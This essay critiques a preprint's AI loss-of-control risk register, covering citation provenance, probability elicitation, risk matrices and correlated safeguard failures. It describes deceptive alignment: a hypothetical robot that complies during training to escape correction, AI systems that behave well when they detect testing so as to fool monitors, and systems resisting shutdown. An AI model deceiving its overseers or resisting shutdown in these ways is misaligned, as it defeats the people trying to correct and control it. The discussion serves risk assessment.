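The preprint cites *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) as the source of a 20% to 40% probability of deceptive alignment, given that an AI system is misaligned.

Hubinger and colleagues explain the idea with an imaginary robot. Its designers want it to go to corner A of a small grid, but it has acquired the goal of reaching corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and the designers can correct it only after the first two. If it goes straight to B, they change its goal and it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A twice, they leave its goal alone, and it can reach B in the remaining three runs. A robot that knew all this would reach B more often if it went to A during training.

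The example shows why a misaligned system might deceive, but not how many would. Hubinger and colleagues then set out three conditions for deceptive alignment. The system must have a goal that extends beyond the next correction, it must understand what its training rewards, and it must expect the threat of correction to end. They warn that whether these conditions are possible is a separate question from whether they are likely. Neither the definition of deceptive alignment nor the discussion of its conditions includes a percentage. The preprint also credits the paper with finding that AI systems subvert about 65% of "self-updates", a claim that would need an experiment or a forecast to support it.

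### How a guess acquires a citation

Figures like these can arise without anyone intending to mislead. Suppose a report describes audits as "moderately effective". An assessor needs a number, so she enters a failure probability of 40% to 60% and names the report in the source column. A colleague copies the row into a slide as "audits fail 40–60% of the time", with the same citation. Another author then cites the report for that figure, perhaps without opening it. The assessor's guess now looks like the report's finding, and several documents appear to confirm it.

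A percentage can also change between the preprint's notes and its table. For both preventive barriers on international governance, the notes give a range of 40% to 60%, but the table gives 45% to 65%.

Steven Greenberg traced this process through a whole literature in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009). He mapped 242 papers on the belief that a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease damages the muscles of people with a rare muscle disorder. Some authors cited a hypothesis as if it were an established fact, and papers that cast doubt on the belief received few citations.

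Ordinary misquotation is also common. Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas (2025) pooled 46 studies that had checked citations in medical papers against their sources. About 17% of the citations were inaccurate, and about half of those errors were serious. They found no sign of improvement over time. If 8% of citations are seriously wrong, a register of 42 rows with one citation each would contain three or four serious errors. The number may be higher, because medical papers usually pass through editors and reviewers, while a company's register may not.

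Language models can also cite sources that do not exist. William Walters and Esther Wilder (2023) had ChatGPT write short papers on 42 topics and checked the 636 works it cited. They found that 55% of the works cited by GPT-3.5 and 18% of those cited by GPT-4 did not exist. Those models are now old, but invented references still get published. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, reported 100 invented citations that reviewers had missed in 51 of the 4,841 papers (about 1%) accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning.

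The works discussed above all exist, so checking only that each reference is real would miss all of the preprint's doubtful attributions. If an assessor uses a language model to find sources, she needs to ask it for the exact passage and then search for that passage in the document herself.

### The defence that every number is subjective

One could reply that this makes little difference, because the preprint openly states that its estimates are subjective. If a probability is a degree of belief, a failure probability of 0.60 is someone's opinion whether or not it appears in a report, and citing a page number won't make that opinion more accurate.

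An assessor may use her own judgement, and for a barrier that nobody has built, she may have no alternative. But if she presents that judgement as somebody else's, readers will think another person studied the question and reached that figure. If she credits her guesses to Gladstone, RAND and Carlsmith, her register will also appear to combine the views of three sources when it contains only hers.

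A false attribution also makes the number harder to correct. A critic who thinks 65% is too high for shutdown resistance would go to Carlsmith's report for the reasoning and find an argument about something else. If Carlsmith changed his mind, the assessor wouldn't know whether her value should change.

His six probabilities multiply to about 5%, but in May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. His report is a good example of how to label a judgement. He calls the numbers subjective and unstable, asks readers to hold them "very lightly", and explains what drives each one. He reports that low and high values for the steps give totals from about 1% to 40%, and that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. His figures are no less subjective than the preprint's, but readers know whose they are and how firmly he holds them.

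By this standard, many of the 15 notes with "no direct quote" are among the better ones in the appendix. Their writers acknowledge that they made an inference, and in most cases they only need to add that the resulting number is their own.

### Four kinds of provenance

Provenance is the record of where a number came from and what the assessor did to it. The assessor finds the passage in the original document, copies it exactly, and notes the page and edition. She then writes down the event, conditions and period that the passage covers, and compares them with her own entry. This comparison would have caught the mismatch in the 65% entry for shutdown resistance, even though the number does appear in Carlsmith's report.

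She can then put the value into one of four classes.

| Class | What it means | Example | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | The source gives this number for the same event, conditions and period | Carlsmith's 65%, in a row about whether such AI systems become feasible by 2070 | The source's own range, or a wider one if its authors seem overconfident |
| Calculated | The assessor derives the number from stated figures and shows the arithmetic | The product of Carlsmith's first four steps | The result of repeating the calculation with low and high inputs |
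| Carried over | The source gives the number for another setting | The 0.1 failure probability of an operator in a well-designed industrial system, applied to someone watching an AI system | Wider than the source's range, to allow for the difference between the settings |
| Assessor's judgement | No source gives the number or the figures needed to calculate it | The 0.60 for containment | Whatever range survives a proper elicitation, usually the widest of the four |

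If a value combines inputs from several classes, it belongs in the weakest of them. For example, if an assessor multiplies a stated probability by her own guess, the result is a judgement, even if the multiplication is exact.

The preprint gives every barrier a range of the same width, regardless of where the value came from. Under the scheme above, a value reclassified from "stated" to "assessor's judgement" would normally get a wider range, and the assessor should also reconsider the midpoint. If she chose 0.65 only because she thought Carlsmith had stated it, a wider range centred on 0.65 would still depend on her mistake.

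The classes record how a number reached the register, not how reliable it is. A company's careful judgement about a filter it has run for years may deserve a narrower range than a figure somebody stated in passing. In such cases, the analyst can depart from the usual widths if she writes down why.

### Scoring the quality of a number

An assessor can record quality separately with NUSAP, a notation that Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz set out in their 1990 book *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For the preprint's kill switches, the numeral is 0.60. The unit is the probability of failure each time someone tries to shut down an AI system that resists. The spread is the range, and the assessment is a short verdict on the estimate's reliability, such as "low confidence, could easily be wrong in either direction".

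The pedigree is a set of scores, usually from 0 to 4, for how people produced the number. Common criteria include these:

- **Proxy:** how closely the thing estimated matches the thing the register needs. An exact match scores 4.
- **Empirical basis:** from speculation (0) through educated guesses (1) to a large set of direct measurements (4).
- **Method:** from no visible rigour (0) to the best available practice (4).
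- **Validation:** from no check at all (0) to comparison with independent measurements of the same quantity (4).

The next table shows one way to score three entries. The first is an imaginary company's filter, which testers have attacked 10,000 times. The second is a probability of power-seeking calculated from Carlsmith's figures, and the third is an assessor's own estimate for kill switches.

| Criterion | Tested filter | Power-seeking | Kill switches |
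|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Empirical basis | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Method | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Validation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The last two entries have the same average for different reasons. The kill-switch estimate addresses exactly the right question but has no evidence behind it, so the company should run shutdown tests. Carlsmith's reasoning is more developed, but his event doesn't quite match the register's, so an assessor needs to adjust his estimate for the difference. An assessor who kept only the averages would lose this information. The scores are judgements, so two people should score each entry separately and discuss any large differences.

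Pedigree scores also help her decide which notes to check first. Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues (2005) plot each input's pedigree against its influence on the result, and give priority to inputs that are both weak and influential. In the preprint's sensitivity analysis, the base probabilities of the six threats have the most influence. Setting them all to their lowest values lowers the chance of losing control to about 8.2%, and setting them all to their highest raises it to about 17.9%. Access control has the smallest effect of the groups tested, about 4% of the total either way. Someone with limited time should therefore trace the six base probabilities before looking for Gladstone's 45%.

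### Two rows rewritten

The preprint gives power-seeking a base probability of 0.18. The authors write in the note that the AI Impacts survey's 5% median extinction risk "implies" about 18% for power-seeking, again without showing how. Carlsmith's figures do allow a calculation. The probabilities of the first four steps multiply to 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.135, the chance that AI systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070.

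The 0.135 figure can't go straight into the base column, because Carlsmith's estimate already allows for precautions. For example, he expects testing to reveal many problems before release and regulation to make reckless use less attractive. If the assessor accepts his numbers and counts the same event, the chance without the row's barriers should therefore be higher than 0.135, but she has to judge how much higher.

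For redundant kill switches, the preprint bases its range of 0.50 to 0.70 on the supposed 65%. Without that support, the assessor can keep 0.60 as her own estimate, but she needs a range that reflects how little she knows. The new values below are illustrative.

| | Power-seeking and gathering of resources | Redundant kill switches |
|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.18 (0.12 to 0.25) | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.70) |
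| Event | By 2070, AI systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage, if nobody adopts the three barriers in this row | An AI system resists shutdown and none of the switches stops it within an hour |
| Source | Carlsmith, closing section on probabilities: 65%, 80%, 40% and 65% for the first four steps | None found. Carlsmith's 65% figures describe other events |
| What the assessor did | Multiplied the four figures to get 0.135, then raised the result because his estimate includes precautions | Estimated the value directly |
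| Class | Assessor's judgement, with a calculated lower limit | Assessor's judgement |
| New value | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.50) | 0.60 (0.30 to 0.90) |
| Reason to revise | Carlsmith publishes new figures for the separate steps | Results from shutdown tests on AI agents |

The lower limit for power-seeking may be too low, because Carlsmith raised his overall estimate without giving new figures for each step in the report.

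The wider ranges change the final result even where the middle value stays the same. With every other input at its original most likely value, raising the kill switches' failure probability from 0.30 to 0.90 raises the total chance of losing control from 11.4% to 13.5%. That increase is about two-thirds of the width of the preprint's published 90% interval. Raising the power-seeking probability from 0.14 to 0.50, with the other inputs again held fixed, raises the total from 12.0% to 16.0%, above the top of that interval.

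## Turning words, bands and ranges into distributions

An assessor's sources often give only a word such as "medium", a band such as 5 to 25%, or a range such as 30 to 50%. Before a simulation can draw random values from any of these, the assessor has to decide how probable each value is, which adds information that the source did not contain.

### What readers take "likely" to mean

One reader may take "likely" to mean at least 50% while another takes it to mean at least 75%. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* uses this example to sum up several reviews, which found that interpretations vary more between people than within the same person. People have translated the vaguer phrase "not certain" into probabilities from 5% to 70%, according to Teigen (2022) in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. A doctor may also call a tumour "possibly" malignant out of politeness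 when she thinks it probably is, and an engineer may likewise understate the chance that a colleague's safeguard will fail.

Many organisations therefore publish a scale that ties each word to a range of percentages, but readers often ignore it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. They then measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, if a reader answered 1–15% for "very unlikely", which officially means 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. Readers who saw only the words had an average overlap of 32%. Printing the official range in brackets after each word raised it to 66%, while a link to the full scale or a pop-up note helped little. In an earlier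 experiment with sentences about climate change, participants opened the linked scale only one time in eight.

The order of word and number may matter too. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research in which "unlikely (20% chance)" pulled readers towards extreme outcomes, but "20% chance (unlikely)" did not. A register should probably put the number first.

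The scales also differ. The table compares the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, with the yardstick in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| Probability | IPCC | UK intelligence yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Very unlikely (also "unlikely") | Remote chance |
| 0.15 | Unlikely | Highly unlikely |
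| 0.45 | About as likely as not | Realistic possibility |
| 0.50 | About as likely as not | No term |
| 0.70 | Likely | Likely or probable |

The categories on the IPCC scale overlap, so two terms fit a probability of 0.03. "Unlikely", for example, covers 0 to 33%. The British yardstick has gaps between its categories, and 0.50 falls in one of them.

Neither scale defines "medium", the word that accompanies 0.45 and 0.50 in the bow-tie preprint. A process engineer used to operators failing one time in ten might call 0.10 medium and 0.50 hopeless. If a source gives only a word like this, the assessor should ask its author for a number before relying on her own judgement.

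British analysts also rate their confidence, separately from the probability, as high, moderate or low based on how sound the evidence is. An assessor can use the probability word to place the middle of her distribution and the confidence rating to help set its width.

### Scores from 1 to 5

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) scores each of 95 risks from 1 to 5 on its likelihood over two years for malicious risks and five years for the rest. A score of 1 means below 0.2%, 2 means 0.2–1%, 3 means 1–5%, 4 means 5–25%, and 5 means above 25%. Verbal labels can mislead even when the percentages are published. The guide labels 5–25% "High", while Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* labels the same band "highly unlikely". Both labels make sense, since a 15% chance is high for a national disaster, but the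 disaster is still unlikely to happen.

These bands suit rare events but would not distinguish between the preprint's mitigations, because every failure probability in its ranges, from 0.30 to 0.80, would score 5.

Scores like these are ordinal, meaning they give only an order. Under the bands, a risk scored 4 for likelihood is about 25 times as likely as one scored 2, not twice as likely. Multiplying a likelihood score by an impact score therefore gives a number with no fixed meaning. If risk A scores 3 for both likelihood and impact, and risk B scores 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact, the products are 9 and 10, so B ranks first. If the five steps of both scales are relabeled 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, their order stays the same, but A's product becomes 16 and B's becomes 12, so A ranks first.

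Adding likelihood and impact scores can be valid even when multiplying them is not. Each likelihood band starts about five times as high as the one below it, so the scores behave roughly like logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying likelihood and harm. This works only if each step of the impact scale also represents a fivefold increase in harm.

Bands also hide large differences and exaggerate small ones. Suppose audits cut the chance of one threat from 26% to 24%, while a filter cuts the chance of another from 24% to 6%. On the British scale, the first threat's score falls from 5 to 4 and the second's stays at 4. The audits look useful and the filter looks worthless, although the filter cut the chance by 18 percentage points and the audits by only two.

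### How a risk matrix can rank risks wrongly

A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood and severity bands, usually coloured from green to red. The mathematical analysis in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (e.g. less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

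In this example with invented figures, a company wants to know which of two safeguards leaves more risk so it can improve that one first. Attackers test each safeguard once a year. The company scores failure probabilities in bands 0.20 wide and losses in bands $2 million wide.

| | Filter on harmful requests | Human approval of outgoing messages |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0.41 | 0.39 |
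| Failure score | 3 | 2 |
| Loss if it fails | $4.1 million | $7.9 million |
| Loss score | 3 | 4 |
| Product of the scores | 9 | 8 |
| Expected yearly loss | $1.7 million | $3.1 million |

If the company followed the scores, it would improve the filter first, but human approval leaves nearly twice the expected loss. The scores understate approval's values because these lie just below the top of their bands, while the filter's values lie just above the bottom of theirs.

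In this case the safeguard that fails more often guards against the smaller loss. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for risks with this negative correlation between frequency and severity, because they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. In a register of such pairs, the matrix would misrank every pair, while a coin toss would misrank about half. The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that ranking errors can occur even without correlation. Negative correlation makes them more common, and AI registers may well have it, since minor misuse happens often and catastrophes are rare.

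*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises matrices but acknowledges that they remain popular because they are simple, people understand the colours at once, and they seem to suit projects with little data. A dozen people can place 50 risks on a grid in an afternoon, whereas eliciting 50 distributions would take months. If one person puts a risk in the green corner and another puts it in the red, they will see that they disagree and can discuss why.

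This defence holds if the company uses the matrix only to sort risks into broad groups and the risks differ greatly in size. The bands also need written definitions in percentages and units of harm. Without them, Cox warns, two users may rate the same risk in opposite ways. The assessor should keep each person's original estimate and return to it before ranking risks of similar size or deciding how to spend money. Converting estimates of 0.41 and 0.39 to scores of 3 and 2 only loses information.

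### What "30 to 50%" can mean

A range avoids the faults of a score, but people use the same notation for different things. The preprint's range for limits on computing power, 0.30 to 0.50, could mean at least four things:

- The failure probability cannot lie outside 30–50%.
- The assessor is 90% sure that it lies between 30% and 50%.
- The most optimistic expert said 30% and the most pessimistic said 50%.
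- The limits fail 30% of the time in some countries and 50% of the time in others.

A range may also just define a word. An analyst who writes "very unlikely (5–20%)" is explaining what the phrase covers, and might herself be almost sure that the probability is 8%. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* suggests dropping the words, so that a range clearly refers to the analyst's own interval. This matters for the preprint because several of its notes turn a word such as "medium" into 40–60%, and an assessor who uses that range as the limits of a distribution is treating the word's definition as a measure of uncertainty.

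The preprint treats its ranges as absolute limits. If the range is really a 90% interval, the triangular distribution has to extend beyond it to leave 5% on each side. For a symmetrical triangle that reaches a distance w either side of its peak, the chance of a value more than d above the peak is

(w − d)² ÷ (2w²)

Setting this to 0.05 with d = 0.10 gives w = 0.146, so the triangle runs from about 25% to 55%. The same formula gives the limits for other readings.

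| How much of the distribution lies between 30% and 50% | Limits of the triangle |
|---|---|
| All of it | 30% and 50% |
| 90% | 25% and 55% |
| 80% | 22% and 58% |
| 50% | 6% and 74% |

The lower rows are plausible. In the experiments on overconfidence, ranges that people were 98% sure of typically contained the true value only 55% to 80% of the time. If the 30–50% range is equally overconfident, the triangle's upper limit should be between 58% and 70%. A weak source is another reason to widen the triangle.

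The last two of the four meanings need different treatment. If the range spans the experts' best guesses, the assessor should go back to each expert's own range. If it describes differences between countries, she should first ask which country matters. A smuggler will buy chips where enforcement is weakest, so the relevant failure probability is 50%. A distribution centred on 40% would understate the risk, however wide she made it.

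### Choosing the shape

Once she knows what the range means, the assessor has to choose a shape. A uniform distribution treats every value between two limits as equally probable. A triangular one adds a most likely value. A beta distribution is a smooth curve over all values from 0 to 1, which makes it a natural choice for a probability. Two numbers, a and b, fix its shape. Its height at a failure probability p is proportional to

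pᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

and its mean is a ÷ (a + b). All three can have the same 90% interval of 30–50% and still differ outside it.

| Distribution | Values it allows | Chance of a failure probability above 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.29 to 0.51 | 0 |
| Triangular | 0.25 to 0.55 | 0 |
| Beta, with a = 26 and b = 39 | 0 to 1 | About 0.7% |

We can also interpret a beta distribution as the result of a series of tests. Someone who starts with a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 (a = b = 1) adds 1 to a for every failure she sees and 1 to b for every success, provided that each test is independent and has the same chance of failure. She would reach a = 26 and b = 39 after 63 tests with 25 failures. A 90% interval of 30–50% therefore implies about as much knowledge as 63 tests would give, although nobody has ever tried global limits on computing power. The preprint's narrower triangle, with absolute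 limits at 30% and 50%, has the same standard deviation as a beta distribution after about 140 tests.

A beta distribution also makes a judgement easy to update. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for AI because these methods can combine an expert's prior belief with limited data, such as a new evaluation. Suppose an expert's estimate of a filter's failure probability fits a = 4 and b = 6, which gives a mean of 0.40 and a 90% interval from 0.17 to 0.66. If the filter then fails in 12 of 20 realistic attacks, a becomes 16, b becomes 14, and the mean rises to 0.53.

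As a rule, an assessor can choose the shape by what she knows:

- If she has test results, or an interval without firm limits, she should use a beta distribution.
- If she has a best guess and can defend both limits, a triangular one is simple and easy to explain.
- If she has defensible limits and no reason to favour any value between them, she can use a uniform one.

A uniform distribution is less neutral than it looks. Suppose an analyst knows only that a failure probability lies between 0.001 and 1. A uniform distribution gives about a 90% chance that it exceeds 0.1. If she thinks each order of magnitude is equally likely, she should instead give a one-third chance to each of the three tenfold bands (0.001 to 0.01, 0.01 to 0.1, and 0.1 to 1).

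An uneven triangle also moves the mean away from the most likely value. The mean of a triangular distribution is the average of its three values, so the preprint's 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30 for deceptive alignment have a mean of 0.217. Several of the preprint's threats have ranges that extend further above the most likely value than below it, which largely explains why its simulated median of 12.8% is higher than the 12.4% calculated from the most likely values.

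Before using any distribution, the assessor should check its tails by asking whether she would bet at the odds it implies. The preprint's triangular distribution for limits on computing power gives no chance of a failure probability above 0.50, so she would have to be willing to bet her house against a dollar that the failure probability is not higher than that. If she can describe a plausible way for the limits to fail 80% of the time, she needs a distribution that allows for it.

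Some estimates need a distribution with more than one peak. For example, governments may enforce the limits, in which case the limits might fail 40% of the time, or never adopt them, in which case they always fail. The analyst can give each scenario a probability and have the simulation choose one before it draws a value. A single triangular distribution from 0.30 to 1 would put most of its weight on values between the two scenarios, which neither supports.

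### Belief and Plausibility

All these distributions assume that the assessor can say how probable each value is. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that assessors often can't do this for AI risks, and that forcing them to try makes a lack of knowledge look like randomness.

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die when someone has seen only three of its sides. One has a star and two are blank. Only one side definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star with a strength of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. At most four sides could have a star, which gives a Plausibility of 4/6. Someone who had to state a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three unseen sides.

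An assessor can divide her confidence about a mitigation into three parts that add up to 1: evidence that it will fail, evidence that it will work, and ignorance. Belief in failure is the first part, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. Lohn calculates a probability from the evidence alone, by dividing the first part by the sum of the first two. The preprint's 0.40 for limits on computing power could therefore come from parts of 0.40, 0.60 and 0, or from parts of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90. In the first case, Belief and Plausibility are both 0.40. In the second, Belief is 0.04 and Plausibility is 0.94 because the assessor knows almost nothing, but the register would still show 0.40.

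Lohn recommends separating the two cases by asking how strong the evidence is that an event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions are easy to add to an elicitation.

Combining experts' answers is harder. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of an AI catastrophe. If the rest of their confidence is ignorance, the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32, and the Plausibility is 1 because neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other. The conflict has a weight of 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29, and their agreement on a catastrophe has a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales what is left, which gives 0.03 ÷ 0.71 = 0.042 for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so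 Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.32.

The same two percentages have produced Beliefs from 0.03 to 0.32. Lohn accepts that this variation is an important shortcoming, and adds that people may be worse at estimating Belief than probability because they have had less practice. Both rules also assume that the experts provide independent evidence, which is doubtful if they have read the same reports. The two questions are therefore more useful to a register than the rules for combining the answers.

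### Intervals and probability boxes

An interval is a simpler way to avoid choosing a distribution. The assessor enters 0.30 to 0.70 without saying which values are more probable. She often knows a little more, which she can express with a probability box. For each possible value, the box gives the lowest and highest chance that the true quantity exceeds it, given what she knows.

Suppose an expert is sure that a filter's failure probability lies between 0.30 and 0.70, and thinks it equally likely to be above or below 0.45. Her company will release a model only if there is less than a 10% chance that the filter's failure probability exceeds 0.60. The half of her probability that lies above 0.45 could all fall between 0.45 and 0.60, or all above 0.60. The chance of exceeding 0.60 is therefore anywhere from 0 to 50%, so her estimates don't settle whether the model meets the company's condition.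 Calculating these bounds for every value from 0.30 to 0.70 would give the whole probability box.

A triangular distribution with the same limits and the same midpoint gives an 8% chance, so the company would release the model. If she instead spreads each half of the probability evenly over its own side of 0.45, the chance is 20% and the company would hold it back. Both distributions fit everything she knows, so the release would depend on a shape she had chosen for convenience. She can see this from the box, and she can also see that she should next ask the experts how likely the failure probability is to exceed 0.60.

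A Bayesian, who treats probability as a degree of belief, would reply that the company has to decide anyway. Suppose releasing the model earns $1 million and a failure of the filter would cost $10 million. On average, release pays only if the chance of failure is below 0.10. If the assessor reports a Belief of 0.04 and a Plausibility of 0.94, the company still has to release the model or hold it back, so it has to act as if the chance were either below 0.10 or above it. The Bayesian would rather state a probability openly, so that others can challenge it. For a single decision about a single attack, only the mean of the distribution matters, so triangular distributions from 30% to 50% and from 6% to 74%, both centred on 40%, would lead to the same choice.

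The company could plan for the upper limit instead of the average, which may be sensible when failure would be catastrophic. But when people know very little, almost any failure has a Plausibility close to 1, so this rule would block nearly everything, including releases that are probably safe. Lohn does not rule out the Bayesian view and concedes that probability may sometimes be the best tool.

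An assessor can use both approaches in order, first checking whether the company would make the same choice at both ends of the interval or box. If so, she doesn't need to choose a distribution. Otherwise, she and the company can look for evidence that narrows the box, or supply a probability themselves and record it beside the box as their own judgement.

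## Combining several mitigations against one threat

Most threats in a register have more than one mitigation, and harm follows only if all of them fail. The assessor therefore needs the probability that they all fail, which she can't calculate from their individual failure probabilities alone, even if she knows each one exactly.

### The product rule

Multiplying the failure rates of two mitigations can understate how many attacks get past both. Suppose attackers send 100 disguised requests to an AI service. A filter misses 20 of them, and a human reviewer who reads all 100 misses 30. Multiplying 0.20 by 0.30 gives 0.06, or six attacks that get past both. But the 20 that the filter misses are probably the best disguised, so the reviewer might miss 12 of those and only 18 of the other 80. Then 12 attacks get past both, twice as many as the multiplied rates give.

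The correct rule for three mitigations, once the threat has occurred, is

P(all fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed) × P(third fails, given that the first two have failed)

For the filter and the reviewer, this is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. Multiplying the overall failure probabilities, as the bow-tie preprint does, is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one mitigation does not change the probability that the next will fail.

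In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, Sakharov (2026) also expresses the chance of an accident sequence at the Large Hadron Collider as a product of conditional probabilities, but cautions that shared causes and feedback between subsystems can make a simple product inadequate. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook how the probabilities of different events depend on one another.

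Under this rule, the company needs the 0.60, so it should test the reviewer on attacks that the filter missed. A random sample of attacks would measure the 0.30 instead. If no test is possible, the assessor can ask experts a question in the same form: "Out of 100 deceptive systems that monitoring has missed, how many would the alignment techniques also fail to correct?"

### The lowest and highest possible answers

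Without knowing anything about how the failures are related, the assessor can still calculate limits. For n mitigations with failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that all fail lies between

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) and the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

The upper limit holds because the mitigations can't all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails. The lower limit is above zero when failures are so common that they have to overlap. In the preprint, hardware failsafes fail with probability 0.65 and redundant kill switches with probability 0.60. Out of 100 attempts to shut a system down, the failsafes work in 35 and the switches in 40, so at least one works in at most 75, and both fail in at least 25. They can both fail in as many as 60. If the failures were independent, both would fail in 39.

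The table applies the upper limit to all six paths in the preprint, using the most likely values.

| Threat | If failures are independent | If failures coincide as far as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 0.15 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.0162 | 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.060 |
| Power-seeking | 0.18 × 0.50 × 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.0198 | 0.18 × 0.40 = 0.072 |
| Deceptive alignment | 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.0270 | 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.090 |
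| Value lock-in | 0.12 × 0.55 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.0149 | 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.054 |
| Subverted shutdown | 0.14 × 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.0218 | 0.14 × 0.40 = 0.056 |
| Malicious misuse | 0.10 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.0248 | 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.045 |
| Total | 0.124 | 0.377 |

The same inputs therefore give a 12.4% or 37.7% chance of losing control, depending only on how the barriers' failures are related. The lower limit is zero on every path, because in principle the barriers might never all fail together. The published 90% interval, from 11.3% to 14.4%, does not account for uncertainty about how the failures are related.

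Neither extreme is a forecast. The 37.7% figure holds only if a path's other barriers always fail when its most reliable one does, so that they add no protection. Few people would expect this of a treaty and a monitoring tool. The other extreme rests on the assumption that barriers fail independently, and the preprint gives no evidence for it.

The paper acknowledges that assuming independence may understate the effect of correlated failures. It also mistakenly interprets the slightly longer upper tail of its simulated results as a sign of such failures. Every run multiplies the barriers' failure probabilities as if they were independent, so correlated failures have no effect on the tail.

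### Why safeguards for AI may fail together

In engineering, a common-cause failure is a set of failures with a shared cause, such as a flood that disables both a pump and its backup. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, explains that these failures matter because they can undo the benefit of redundancy, and dates the nuclear industry's first guidance on modelling them to 1975.

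Several things could make AI safeguards fail together, including the AI system itself. If it can tell when people are testing it, it may behave well for the red team, the auditors and the monitoring software alike. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can calculate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its generators and breakers, but that modern AI systems don't divide into parts in this way. Corrigibility training and alignment techniques act on the same neural network, so the assessor can't treat their failures as independent.

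Mitigations can also fail together because they depend on the same developer. The same company usually trains the model, runs the tests and decides how to respond to an alarm. If a competitor is about to release a rival product, managers may both shorten the tests and overrule the alarm. Outside auditors would help only if the company couldn't overrule them too.

Companies also use language models to check other language models, and may use the same one to screen requests, review answers and read an agent's logs. A disguise that gets past one of these checks may then get past all three. Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different models' errors are correlated, and that the correlation is substantially higher between models that are individually accurate or that share a developer or base architecture. *Great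 Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much information is lost when ten language models judging other systems' output make correlated errors. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. The ten judges supplied about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for correlated measurements, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × 0.21), gives the same result for ten judges, and only 4.6 for a hundred.

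Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are as strongly correlated as these judges' errors (0.21). The chance that both miss an attack is then 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.21 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.029, nearly three times the 0.01 it would be if their misses were independent. Attackers who look for weaknesses that the monitors share could raise this chance further.

### Failure modes that alignment methods share

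Alignment methods are ways of training or adjusting an AI system so that it doesn't cause harm. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven of them by asking which of seven conditions could make each one fail. The table shows their verdicts on five:

- **Human feedback** trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- **AI feedback** uses another model's ratings, based on written principles.
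- **Weak-to-strong** training uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
- **Debate** has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

| Could this condition make the method fail? | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
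|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't bear the cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| AI abilities become extreme or grow in jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deceptive alignment appears early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes wider misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
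| Training for good behaviour generalises dangerously | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

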